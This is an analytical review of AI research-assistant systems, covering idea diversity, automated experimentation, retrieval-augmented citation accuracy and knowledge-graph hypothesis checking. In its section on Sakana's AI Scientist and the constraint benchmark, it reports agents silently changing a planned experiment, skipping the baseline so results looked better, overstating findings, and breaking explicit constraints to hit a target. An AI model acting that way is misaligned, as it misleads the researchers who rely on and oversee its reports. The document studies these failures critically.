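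These distances may exaggerate the gap between people and models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models describe different ideas in uniform language, while people describe similar ideas in different words. Two model-written proposals, one for a smart kettlebell and one for a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

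In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas from language models with those in published papers by sorting them into categories. They took 11,683 papers, identified four to eight earlier works behind each, and gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. An individual idea of this kind isn't necessarily a bad one, since Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis also made such a connection. The models may have produced more of these ideas because they were prompted to look for gaps across the papers. The human authors also knew much more than the abstracts contained.

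Users can influence a model's ideas by choosing the papers it reads, but some of that influence can pass unnoticed to the search engine, because the order of the papers also matters and few users choose the order of their search results. Wang and colleagues gave models eight papers at a time. Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated from the topic alone. The researchers then removed one paper at a time and measured how the model's probabilities for the finished text changed. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers had the largest influence on all four parts of the proposal, from its motivation to its validation plan. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, whichever came first accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

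### The AI Scientist

The best-known case of an automated study drifting from its plan is almost two years old. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a person will like, such as films. They also had to supply working experiment code, a dataset and two seed ideas. The AI Scientist added ten ideas and passed all 12 to a coding assistant, which could revise the code up to five times. Coding errors prevented five of the 12 experiments from running.

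One seed idea concerned cross-validation, in which a researcher splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has served as the test. Using fewer parts saves computation. The plan was to try two, three, four and five parts, but the code used two every time. The AI Scientist also did not rerun the standard procedure for comparison, which made the new one look better. Beel and colleagues note that the apparent improvement could not be real, because the new procedure can save energy but cannot improve performance.

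Another manuscript presented an algorithm as energy-efficient. Its evidence was higher accuracy and a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, while memory use rose. It did not discuss the significance of the extra memory or whether the one-second difference was more than noise. It relied on the accuracy gain instead of showing the saving that the study was supposed to measure. The AI Scientist's own reviewing module recommended rejecting all seven finished papers but missed the most serious faults.

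Beel and colleagues tested Sakana's software with one small dataset and one code template, and the failure rate they found is weak evidence about current systems. But Si and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their own agent for running experiments, which often skipped or changed steps.

Sakana's successor system, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), no longer needs a code template from the user. It explores a tree of experiments, continuing from the best-performing code, partly because the first version's experiments had been short-sighted. Removing the template gives the system more freedom, but the user loses a file in which they could set the dataset and the baseline.

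### Keeping constraints outside the prompt

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the cross-validation error to the agent storing its plan as text in the prompt. During a long task, code, error messages and results pile up after the original instruction. They may fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. By the fifteenth step, a model might therefore overlook a requirement from the first when it revises the code.

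This account is plausible for long runs, but it fits the cross-validation case poorly. Beel and colleagues found that the assistant added 818 characters to the code in the first revision and that the length did not change in the next four, so the setting was probably wrong from the start. Rasheed and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which 12 models broke explicit constraints in pursuit of a target, at rates from 1.3% to 71.4%. A longer context window would help a model that has lost an instruction, but not one that has misread or disregarded it.

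Their proposed remedy would work in all these cases. The scaffold stores the requirement as data, for instance "number of parts: 2, 3, 4, 5", and a program compares it with the settings in the experiment's log. If three of the settings are missing, the agent cannot proceed to the write-up. This check would have caught the energy claim, however, only if someone had specified beforehand which measurements counted as energy use.

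Several systems from 2026 keep at least part of an investigation's history outside the prompt. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes an agent whose search tree grows to hundreds of experiments, too many to reread at every step. The model works from a compact list of hypotheses and scores, and it can inspect individual experiments and keep notes in an editable memory. EpiCompass, presented in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), links each hypothesis to its evidence and later revisions, and checks the final conclusion against everything collected. On three benchmarks with three models, it outperformed the comparison systems and made fewer unsupported claims. *EPOCH* (2026) proposes a protocol for the evidence an agent must have by the time it promotes a promising candidate to a discovery.

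The user's constraints should be stored in a part of the scaffold that the model cannot change, because a model that can edit its memory can also edit any constraints stored there.

### Fixing the evidence and the path

Another way to add control is to settle the evidence before any reasoning begins. *Evidence-Grounded Tree-Based Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system called EGAS that does this. Its Context Optimizer collects and organises evidence without interpreting it. A separate generator then explores several lines of reasoning and proposes hypotheses. A Diagnostician checks laboratory results for anomalies before the system adds them to the evidence. The developers demonstrated the cycle in a drug-discovery team, from suggesting a target to laboratory validation.

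Separating evidence collection from reasoning lets a scientist intervene between the two stages. She can read the evidence, remove a retracted paper, freeze the collection and run the generator again. It is probably hard to keep interpretation out of the first stage, since deciding what is relevant already involves some. The demonstration also doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. That would require a comparison with a system that has the same models and evidence but collects and reasons in a single loop.

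*SciNets* (Dubey, 2026) goes further and fixes the steps of the argument. For each question, it retrieves at most ten papers, and a language model extracts concepts and relations from them to form a graph. A program selects paths through the graph, and the model then turns those paths into hypotheses. The user can also name a "lens", such as information theory. The program adds it to the graph as an extra concept and steers the path through it.

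Dubey tested whether the path survives when the model writes it up, using 14 questions and four methods. The loss is

$$R_{\text{drop}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D_{\text{ground}}}{D_{\text{sym}}}\right)$$

where D_sym is the average length of the paths in the graph and D_ground is the average length of the causal chains recovered from the written hypotheses. A hypothesis fails if its chain contains fewer than two concepts.

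| Method | Length in graph | Length in text | Loss | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 3.21 | 3.07 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Several paths, kept different from one another | 5.14 | 3.14 | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Random walk | 5.00 | 0.93 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Retrieved text without a graph | 5.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

The model apparently reproduced either most of a longer, more varied path or almost none of it. The average chain in the text is about as long with these paths as with the shortest path, but that average includes the failures. If 42.9% of the hypotheses kept no real chain, the others must have kept about five concepts each.

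Path length does not fully explain the failures. In a separate test of six questions, paths about forgetting in neural networks averaged 4.8 steps and survived almost intact in the text, while paths about Alzheimer's disease averaged only 3.4 steps and disappeared entirely. The Alzheimer's question used the information-theory lens, so the route the user chose led to a hypothesis with no recoverable chain of reasoning. Dubey attributes such cases to sparse literature and interprets them as the model avoiding an invented connection. That may be right, but a poor write-up or a failure to extract the chain would produce the same result.

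The method without a graph probably scored zero because the measure is based on a structure that this method was never given. Dubey did not test whether any hypothesis was correct, and the model that wrote the hypotheses also scored their novelty and feasibility. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusions that a graph can control the shape of an argument and that short paths are best preserved in the written text.

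### Human checkpoints

*HypoChainer* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets a biologist intervene between its stages. First, a neural network separate from the language model predicts new links in a knowledge graph, such as a drug for a disease, and supplies a path for each. The biologist chooses which predictions to pursue and edits a chain of hypotheses drafted by the language model. The system then looks for predictions that match the chain. The user can switch between answers drawn only from the local graph and answers that also use the language model's wider knowledge, and the chat window changes colour as a reminder of the setting.

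In one session, a cancer researcher looked for pairs of genes whose joint loss kills a cancer cell. Many of the highest-ranked predictions relied on a type of relation that he considered biologically uninformative. He filtered out the predictions that relied only on it, and the pair BRCA1 and USP1 rose from 25th place to second.

The same session shows how a restriction can lapse. The researcher found that the graph was missing a link between gene transcription and DNA repair, and he added it after the language model's output described it as scientifically valid. From then on, a search restricted to the graph could return this link like any other entry. Jiang and colleagues sensibly limit such additions to small, verified updates, but each entry also needs a label showing its source.

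Jiang and colleagues also ran a user study in which 12 graduate students looked for drug mechanisms for haemophilia B. Four of the six who used HypoChainer completed the task, compared with two of the six who used a version with only a language model. Even if the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time with so few people. The HypoChainer group rated their hypotheses as more coherent, but found the system more complex and somewhat harder to learn.

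A checkpoint is useful only if the user acts on what it reveals. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit model-written text about scientific papers. The researchers used ordinary citations for one task and, for the other, an interface that marked unsupported claims and findings the model had left out. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface but relied on its text just as much. Time was short and the display was cluttered, so a simpler design might work better. Even so, a logged approval is weak evidence that a scientist checked anything.

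### What tight constraints exclude

The cancer researcher told Jiang and colleagues that rule-based filters would "definitely miss a lot of results that don't fit perfectly". A limit of 1,000 candidates would have removed fish oil from the ranking in which it came 1,025th. Restricting the candidates to approved drugs would probably have removed it too, because Swanson was writing about a dietary oil. Similarly, Dubey says the shortest paths in SciNets are reliable but tend to repeat what a field already believes.

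A system can reduce this drawback by recording what each constraint removed. The scientist can then loosen one constraint and see what returns, much as a CONGEN user could drop the assumption about small rings.

She can also keep each run narrow and change the papers between runs. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas from ten different sets of papers, four of their five retrieval methods produced 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than the topic alone. The fifth produced no gain because it built its sets by following chains of citations, which made the sets more alike. The average gain in variety over using no papers disappeared with the 2026 versions of the models, mainly because those models gave more varied ideas without any literature. The papers still improved quality, and by more than before.

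## What does retrieval fix, and what does it leave unfixed?

Retrieval-augmented generation takes several steps, and each one settles something that the reader of the finished answer can no longer see.

### From a paper to a citation

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every paper in the collection into passages called chunks, because whole papers would soon fill the prompt and most of their text is irrelevant to a given question. OpenScholar, a literature system from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, uses blocks of 250 words. As Asai, He and colleagues explain in *OpenScholar* (2024), the program also adds the paper's title to each block, since a sentence such as "the second group did not improve" means little without it. Even with the title, if the paper defines the second group three pages earlier, the definition is in another chunk and the model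 may never receive it.

A neural network called an embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects should get similar vectors. When a physician asks about Raynaud's syndrome, the network turns the question into a vector as well, and the program compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, the measure that Si and colleagues used to find duplicate ideas:

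$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator cancels the effect of their lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

The program takes the highest-scoring passages, numbers them, and puts them in the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite passages by number. The model writes its answer with a passage number after each claim, and the program replaces each number with the stored details of the paper. Since the model supplies only a number, it cannot invent an author or a journal for a citation. Asai and colleagues found no invented papers among OpenScholar's citations, whereas GPT-4o without retrieval invented 79% of its citations in computer science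 and 95% in biomedicine.

Retrieval largely settles whether a cited source exists, and it lets a model use papers that came out after its training. It is harder to determine whether the source supports the claim and whether the answer depended on it.

### Similarity and entailment

Two sentences can have very similar embeddings and still contradict each other, for example "fish oil reduces attacks" and "fish oil does not reduce attacks". The crudest kind of embedding gives each word its own place in the vector, with a 1 if the word occurs and a 0 if it doesn't. If we count "reduces" and "reduce" as one word, the first sentence has four words, the second has six, and they share four. Their cosine similarity is 4/(√4 × √6), or 0.82. The sentence "omega-3 supplements prevent episodes" broadly agrees with the first sentence but shares no words with it, so their similarity is 0.

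Modern embedding models are much better at matching paraphrases. They are less likely to separate opposite claims, which share a topic and would appear in the same kinds of article. Asai and colleagues trained OpenScholar's embedding model on unlabeled scientific text, so the training data didn't mark which passages agree. This does little harm in search, because a physician who wants to know whether fish oil works should also see the trials in which it failed. It becomes a problem if someone treats a high similarity score as a sign that a passage supports a claim.

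Cosine similarity is the same whichever sentence comes first, so it can't show which of two sentences entails the other. "All the patients improved" entails "some of the patients improved", but not the reverse.

Many systems add a second, slower comparison called reranking. Because the embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, a program can prepare millions of passage vectors in advance. A reranker processes the two texts together, so it can take into account how a "not" in the passage bears on the question. Running it on a whole collection would take far too long, so the program applies it only to the passages the first search returned.

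Reranking improves the selection, but the score usually still measures relevance. To train their reranker, Asai and colleagues had a language model rate passages from 1 to 5 for relevance to a question. They used passages rated 4 or 5 as good examples and those rated 1 or 2 as bad ones. A trial in which fish oil failed would deserve a 5 for the question "does fish oil help?", but it would not support the answer "yes". To catch that mistake, a person or another model has to compare the passage with the claim.

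### PaperQA2

PaperQA2, an agent built by FutureHouse, the organisation behind Robin, uses a language model to examine passages one by one. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes its four tools. The first turns the request into keywords and finds candidate papers. The second ranks passages from those papers by vector similarity and sends the top 30 to a language model, which summarises what each contributes to the question and scores its relevance. The third writes an answer from the best summaries. The fourth follows citations to and from papers already found to be relevant. The agent chooses the order in which to use the tools and can search again if it finds too little.

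A summary written to answer the question "does fish oil help?" ought to mention that a trial found no benefit, so summarizing with the question in mind can reveal a contradiction that a similarity score would miss. When Skarlinski and colleagues removed this step, accuracy fell significantly. However, using GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B, weaker models of the time, to write the summaries was worse than leaving the step out. The final answer also rests on a model's summary instead of the paper's own words, so a reader needs both to trace an error.

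PaperQA2 was tested on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings reported in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. It replied that it had insufficient information, which was an allowed response, 21.9% of the time. It was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for nine biologists and doctoral students who had about a week and full internet access and were paid for good performance. Over all the questions, including unanswered ones, the scores were 66.0% and 67.7%, which is no real difference. The "superhuman" in the paper's title therefore refers to the system's accuracy on the questions it answered, and part of that advantage came from declining the others.

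In another test, PaperQA2 wrote encyclopaedia articles on 240 human genes. Experts judged 375 statements from these articles and the corresponding Wikipedia pages without knowing which was which. The citations did not support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. This is good evidence because people checked each statement against its source. Wikipedia is a modest standard for a specialist, though, and 13.5% is still about one statement in seven.

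The same team also used PaperQA2 to look for disagreements in the literature. A program extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 biology papers, and PaperQA2 searched for published work that contradicted them. It reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper. Searching by similarity helps here, because a contradicting paper is likely to concern the same gene or drug. The language model then has to judge whether the two findings conflict, and experts agreed with 70% of the contradictions they reviewed.

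### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Suppose a model writes four sentences about fish oil and cites two of the studies described earlier, the mackerel-diet experiment and the 1989 trial.

| Statement in the answer | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A week on a mackerel diet made platelets clump less readily | Mackerel study | Yes |
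| Fish oil delayed attacks in primary Raynaud's | 1989 trial | Yes |
| Fish oil delayed attacks in secondary Raynaud's | 1989 trial | No |
| Patients with Raynaud's can have abnormally viscous blood | None | – |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow. The answer contains three citations and two of them are good, so its precision is 2/3, or 67%. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that have adequate support from their citations. Two of the four statements pass, so recall is 50%. A combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

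$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.50}{0.67 + 0.50} \approx 0.57$$

Several cited sources can jointly support a sentence, but a citation that adds no support lowers precision. Recall is needed too, because a model can get perfect precision by citing one easily supported sentence and leaving twenty others uncited. Neither measure checks whether the source is right, so a citation to a badly run trial that supports a false statement would score well on both.

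### OpenScholar

*Nature* published the OpenScholar paper on 4 February 2026. The November 2024 preprint by Asai and colleagues describes the system and its tests in detail.

OpenScholar holds 45 million open-access papers, split into well over 200 million chunks. For each question, it retrieves the 100 most similar chunks. It also searches Semantic Scholar by keyword, keeping the ten most cited papers for each query, and runs a web search of academic sites. The reranker then orders all the results, with a bonus for highly cited papers and a limit of three passages per paper. The bonus makes sense for a literature review, but it could hinder a scientist looking for neglected findings like those Swanson connected.

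The language model drafts an answer from the best passages, usually ten for a question that spans several papers. It then writes up to three comments on its draft, such as that the draft covers only one type of experiment. If the model notes a gap, the system searches again before the model revises the draft. Finally, the model looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations to passages it has already received.

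The team built a test of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. For 100 of the computer-science questions, experts also listed what a good answer should contain. The table shows how several systems, including the later SciRAG, scored on these questions.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 |
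| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| SciRAG with GPT-4o | 69.0 | 34.0 |

*SciRAG* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenScholar's collection but searches it differently. The system drafts an outline, looks for gaps in a first answer, and runs new searches that explore one point in depth or several in parallel. It can follow citations one step forwards or backwards from the papers it finds, and arranges them into chains, for example from a theory to the experiment that tested it. This raised correctness considerably. The citation score was slightly higher than the 31.1 for GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval, but lower than the scores for OpenScholar and PaperQA2.

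Among the four retrieval systems in the table, the ones with better answers have worse citations. Four systems are too few to establish a rule, and OpenScholar's full procedure improved both scores over ordinary retrieval with the same GPT-4o. Still, good answers and good citations don't have to go together. The clearest evidence is that removing OpenScholar's reranker lowered the small model's citation score from 47.9 to 28.2, but its correctness only from 51.3 to 49.6. The answers evidently still contained most of what the graders wanted, although the cited passages were much less suitable. One likely reason is that the model had learned much of the material in training. Asai and colleagues note that the experts' lists often included general background, which language models supply easily.

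### As accurate as human experts?

The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that OpenScholar cited sources "as accurately as human experts". This is true of the test, but both scored surprisingly low. On 108 questions that experts had also answered, the experts' citations scored 44.4% for precision and 41.5% for recall, while OpenScholar with its small model scored 42.5% and 43.2%.

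The scoring is probably too strict, since researchers are unlikely to give an unsuitable source more than half the time in their own field. A small language model judged each sentence separately, so a sentence without a citation counted against the writer even if the citation in the next sentence covered both. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate accuracy. The comparison between people and OpenScholar is still informative because both faced the same test, but the scores don't show what share of OpenScholar's citations a careful reader would accept.

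Sixteen scientists also compared OpenScholar's answers with those of the human experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it used its small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered without retrieval, they preferred its answer to the expert's only 32% of the time. Twelve of the scientists had written answers themselves, but none judged answers to their own questions.

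These preferences are weak evidence of citation accuracy, which the team measured separately. The judges rated organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness. They preferred the GPT-4o version, although its citation scores were lower, at 38.0% for precision and 37.1% for recall. Coverage was a main reason for the choice in 29% of the 59 written explanations the team analysed, and citations were a main reason in 9%.

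The extra length of the chatbot's answers doesn't explain the judges' ratings. In the published study, the two versions' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the human ones, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The preprint describes a check in which the team cut 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the length of a human answer. Judges preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 77% for the full-length ones.

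The judges also complained that OpenScholar sometimes cited outdated or unrepresentative papers. Precision and recall don't measure this problem, because an old paper can fully support a sentence that later work has overturned. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes two successors to OpenScholar. One is a report writer in Ai2's research assistant, Asta. The other, DR Tulu, searches in several steps to produce longer reports.

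### Working links and unsupported claims

Commercial "deep research" agents may visit dozens of pages on the open web to write one long report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined reports from 14 models in May 2026. Their program extracted each claim with its citation, checked whether the link worked and downloaded the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A claim failed the support test if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain.

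For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on topic. Only 39% to 77% of the claims passed the factual test, since a page can be on topic without supporting the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. A reader who clicks on a few links and finds real, relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is sound.

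Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining many pages mixes up which information came from which page. OpenScholar reports a similar effect on a smaller scale. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained for the task gave worse answers and citations when it received more than ten passages, while a version trained for the task maintained its performance with 20.

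Another possible explanation is that a report based on 150 searches probably contains more comparisons and conclusions than one based on two, which is likely to make a few plain claims that stay close to their sources. Comparisons and conclusions rarely follow from a single page. The scoring method would make this worse, because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and some of those may be the model's own commentary rather than claims from the source. Even so, it is a real problem if readers can't tell commentary from reported fact.

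The exact percentages may rest on small samples. The paper does not give the number of claims behind each percentage, and 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14. The proportions of queries that produced a cited report are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model may have answered only 30 of the study's 130 queries. The general decline in both models is more convincing than any single figure, including the drop to 16.7%.

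The length of text that the judges received also matters. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each source, roughly 800 words, which for a scientific paper might cover the abstract and part of the introduction. The paper states no limit for the factual judge. Its outline of the program passes the same downloaded content to both judges, but this does not establish where the text is cut. If the factual judge had the same limit, it would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence was in the results section, and the scores would be too low. The team could have noticed such a fault when it reviewed 50 to 100 of the factual judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it.

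### Could another source have supported the claim?

An unsupported citation can mean that the model found no evidence for its claim, or that it found some and cited the wrong page. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, separated these cases by comparing every statement in an answer with every source the system listed. They recorded the results in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid, C, has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source. The other, S, has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement. From these they calculated

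$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum C}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum S}$$

where the symbol ⊙ multiplies the grids cell by cell, which leaves a 1 only where a citation exists and is correct. In their example, an answer makes seven citations, of which four are correct, so accuracy is 4/7. The sources support the statements in ten places altogether, so thoroughness is 4/10. Accuracy is close to citation precision. Thoroughness asks for more than recall does, because a statement that three sources support would need to cite all three.

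The team put 303 questions to nine search and research systems in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with an accuracy of 79.1%, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. For Perplexity's deep research mode, that share was 97.5%. A longer list of sources didn't guarantee better support. You.com's research mode listed an average of 57 sources and left two-thirds uncited, but 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support.

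It is odd that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate if its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements, unless most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge was a language model, and its decisions about support correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 examples. The ranking of the systems is therefore more trustworthy than the individual percentages. Both audits tested models that their makers have since replaced.

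DeepTRACE also found that many answers were one-sided, a fault that citation scores don't measure. More than half of the questions were about public controversies, and many assumed one side was right, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The deep research modes gave only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers. A physician who asks "why does fish oil help in Raynaud's?" could likewise receive a list of favourable studies, each cited correctly, and never learn about an unfavourable one. It is safer to ask whether fish oil helps, and then to search separately for evidence that it doesn't.

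### Citations that come after the answer

A model can answer from parametric knowledge and then attach a retrieved passage that happens to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

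Almost any model can answer the question "What is the capital of Germany?" from its weights. If the prompt includes a document that names Berlin as the capital, the model may take the answer from there and cite it, or answer from memory and cite the document because it agrees. The reader gets the same sentence with the same citation in both cases. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears in it. Checking whether the cited document supports the answer would catch that mistake, but it can't show whether the model used the document or its memory.

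Wallat and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of word-matching in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it search-engine users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so they assumed that a model citing sources for their content should ignore it.

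The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These are shares of the altered documents, so they do not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the paper's abstract can give that impression.

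The experiment shows fairly clearly that a matching phrase can lead the model to cite a document, but it is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken "Emperor penguin" from a proper source in the prompt, then also cited the altered document because it contained the same phrase. A document about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" might also seem to partly confirm the answer, which would help explain why the model cited relevant documents so much more often than random ones. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the extra text did not change how the model reached its answer, and that they tested only one model.

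If a program writes the answer first and searches for sources afterwards, the sources cannot have influenced the answer. OpenScholar is a less clear case because its model had the passages in its prompt while it wrote, but chose some of the citations in a final pass, after the sentences were finished. The passages may well have shaped those sentences. Without the final pass, the citation score of the GPT-4o version fell from 39.5 to 30.6. The added citations therefore improve the answer's support, but to trace the answer's origin, a reader would need OpenScholar to mark which citations it added later.

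## Does organising the literature as a graph make hypotheses easier to trace?

A citation usually supports one sentence, but a hypothesis like Swanson's joins findings from separate literatures. A knowledge graph lets a reader inspect such a chain of findings one link at a time.

### From a sentence to a path

Suppose a program is adding the 1989 trial of fish oil to a graph. It first picks out the entities, such as "fish oil" and "primary Raynaud's", and gives each a type, such as treatment or disease. It then matches each name to a standard identifier, so that "Raynaud's syndrome" and "Raynaud's phenomenon" share one entry. Next, it stores any relation it finds between the entities as a triple, for example "fish oil – delays attacks in – primary Raynaud's". Finally, it attaches the source passage to the triple.

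A language model often does the extraction, and it can invent a relation just as it can invent a reference. A well-designed program therefore makes the model quote the supporting words, and it discards the triple if a search doesn't find them in the article.

Once the graph exists, a physician can ask for the paths between fish oil and Raynaud's. A breadth-first search collects everything one link away from fish oil, then everything two links away, and continues until it reaches the disease or a limit the user has set. SciNets used paths through this kind of graph to determine the steps of an argument.

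### What a reader can check on a path

A model can write that "fish oil is linked to blood viscosity, which plays a role in Raynaud's". Here "linked to" could mean that fish oil thins the blood, that it thickens the blood, or only that people who eat a lot of fish tend to have thinner blood. In a graph, each link has a type and usually a direction, so the reader can see which meaning the path relies on. The reader can also compare the passages behind neighbouring links to check whether "viscosity" is the same measurement in both. If nobody has reported one of the links, the search finds no path, whereas a model can still write a fluent paragraph that omits the missing step.

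A reader can make the same checks on a paragraph by splitting it into claims and finding a source for each. A graph saves this work but loses detail. If the program shortens the 1989 trial's result to "fish oil treats Raynaud's", it omits that the benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's. The reader can recover this only from the attached passage, so a graph without passages is much less useful for tracing. The conclusion may still not follow even if every link is right, as Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledged about their own method.

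### Checking a chain of ideas

*Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes KG-CoI, an early system that uses a graph both to suggest reasoning steps and to check them. The user asks how two entities, such as a chemical and a gene, are related. KG-CoI searches for paths between them in PubTator3, a graph of relations that software extracted from biomedical articles. A language model turns the paths into keywords, which a search engine uses to fetch abstracts from PubMed. The model then writes a "chain of ideas", a short series of steps that ends in "stimulate", "inhibit" or "no relation".

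To check a step, the program identifies the entities it mentions and looks up every direct link between them in the graph. A second language model decides whether any of these links supports the step. The confidence in a hypothesis H with N steps is the share of steps that pass:

$$\text{confidence}(H) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{correct}(s_i)$$

where correct(sᵢ) is 1 if a link supports step i and 0 otherwise.

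Xiong and colleagues tested KG-CoI on 300 questions. For 200 of them, they deleted a link from the graph and asked the model what the relation had been. The other 100 were about pairs with no direct link. GPT-4o answered 73.3% correctly when prompted directly, 75.7% with retrieved abstracts and 86.0% with KG-CoI. KG-CoI's accuracy dropped to 74.7% without the graph but only to 83.3% without the abstracts, so most of the gain came from the graph.

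This gain may not carry over to new discoveries. Deleting a link from the graph does not remove it from PubMed or from what the model learned in training. The team also favoured links that many publications report, and a model is more likely to know these already. Two entities paired at random may also have fewer paths between them, so a model could recognise some of the "no relation" pairs from how little the graph returned.

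Only 26% to 44% of KG-CoI's steps passed the check, depending on the model and the settings. A true step can fail because the graph may not contain the fact, or because the fact may require two links when the program looks for only one. The checking model also made mistakes. On 100 sampled cases, it agreed with two human annotators 74% and 72% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time. Better answers didn't always come with a higher share of verified steps. With Llama 3.1 70B, KG-CoI raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.3% compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but the share of verified steps fell from 35.2% to 30.8%.

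### Carbon tetrachloride and SLC17A5

One test question concerned carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that damages the liver, and SLC17A5, a gene for a protein that transports sialic acid in cells. The recorded answer was "stimulate". Without outside information, Llama 3.1 8B answered "inhibit", and its reasoning included the claim that the protein transports carbon tetrachloride. With KG-CoI, it received the path "carbon tetrachloride causes liver failure, and liver failure is associated with SLC17A5" and answered "stimulate", which Xiong and colleagues counted as correct.

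Both links are in the graph, but the answer does not follow from them. "Associated with" doesn't distinguish an increase from a decrease, so the same path would equally support "inhibit". A longer list of paths included one through silymarin, a milk-thistle extract, which is negatively correlated with both the solvent and the gene. This hints at a positive correlation between the solvent and the gene but doesn't establish one.

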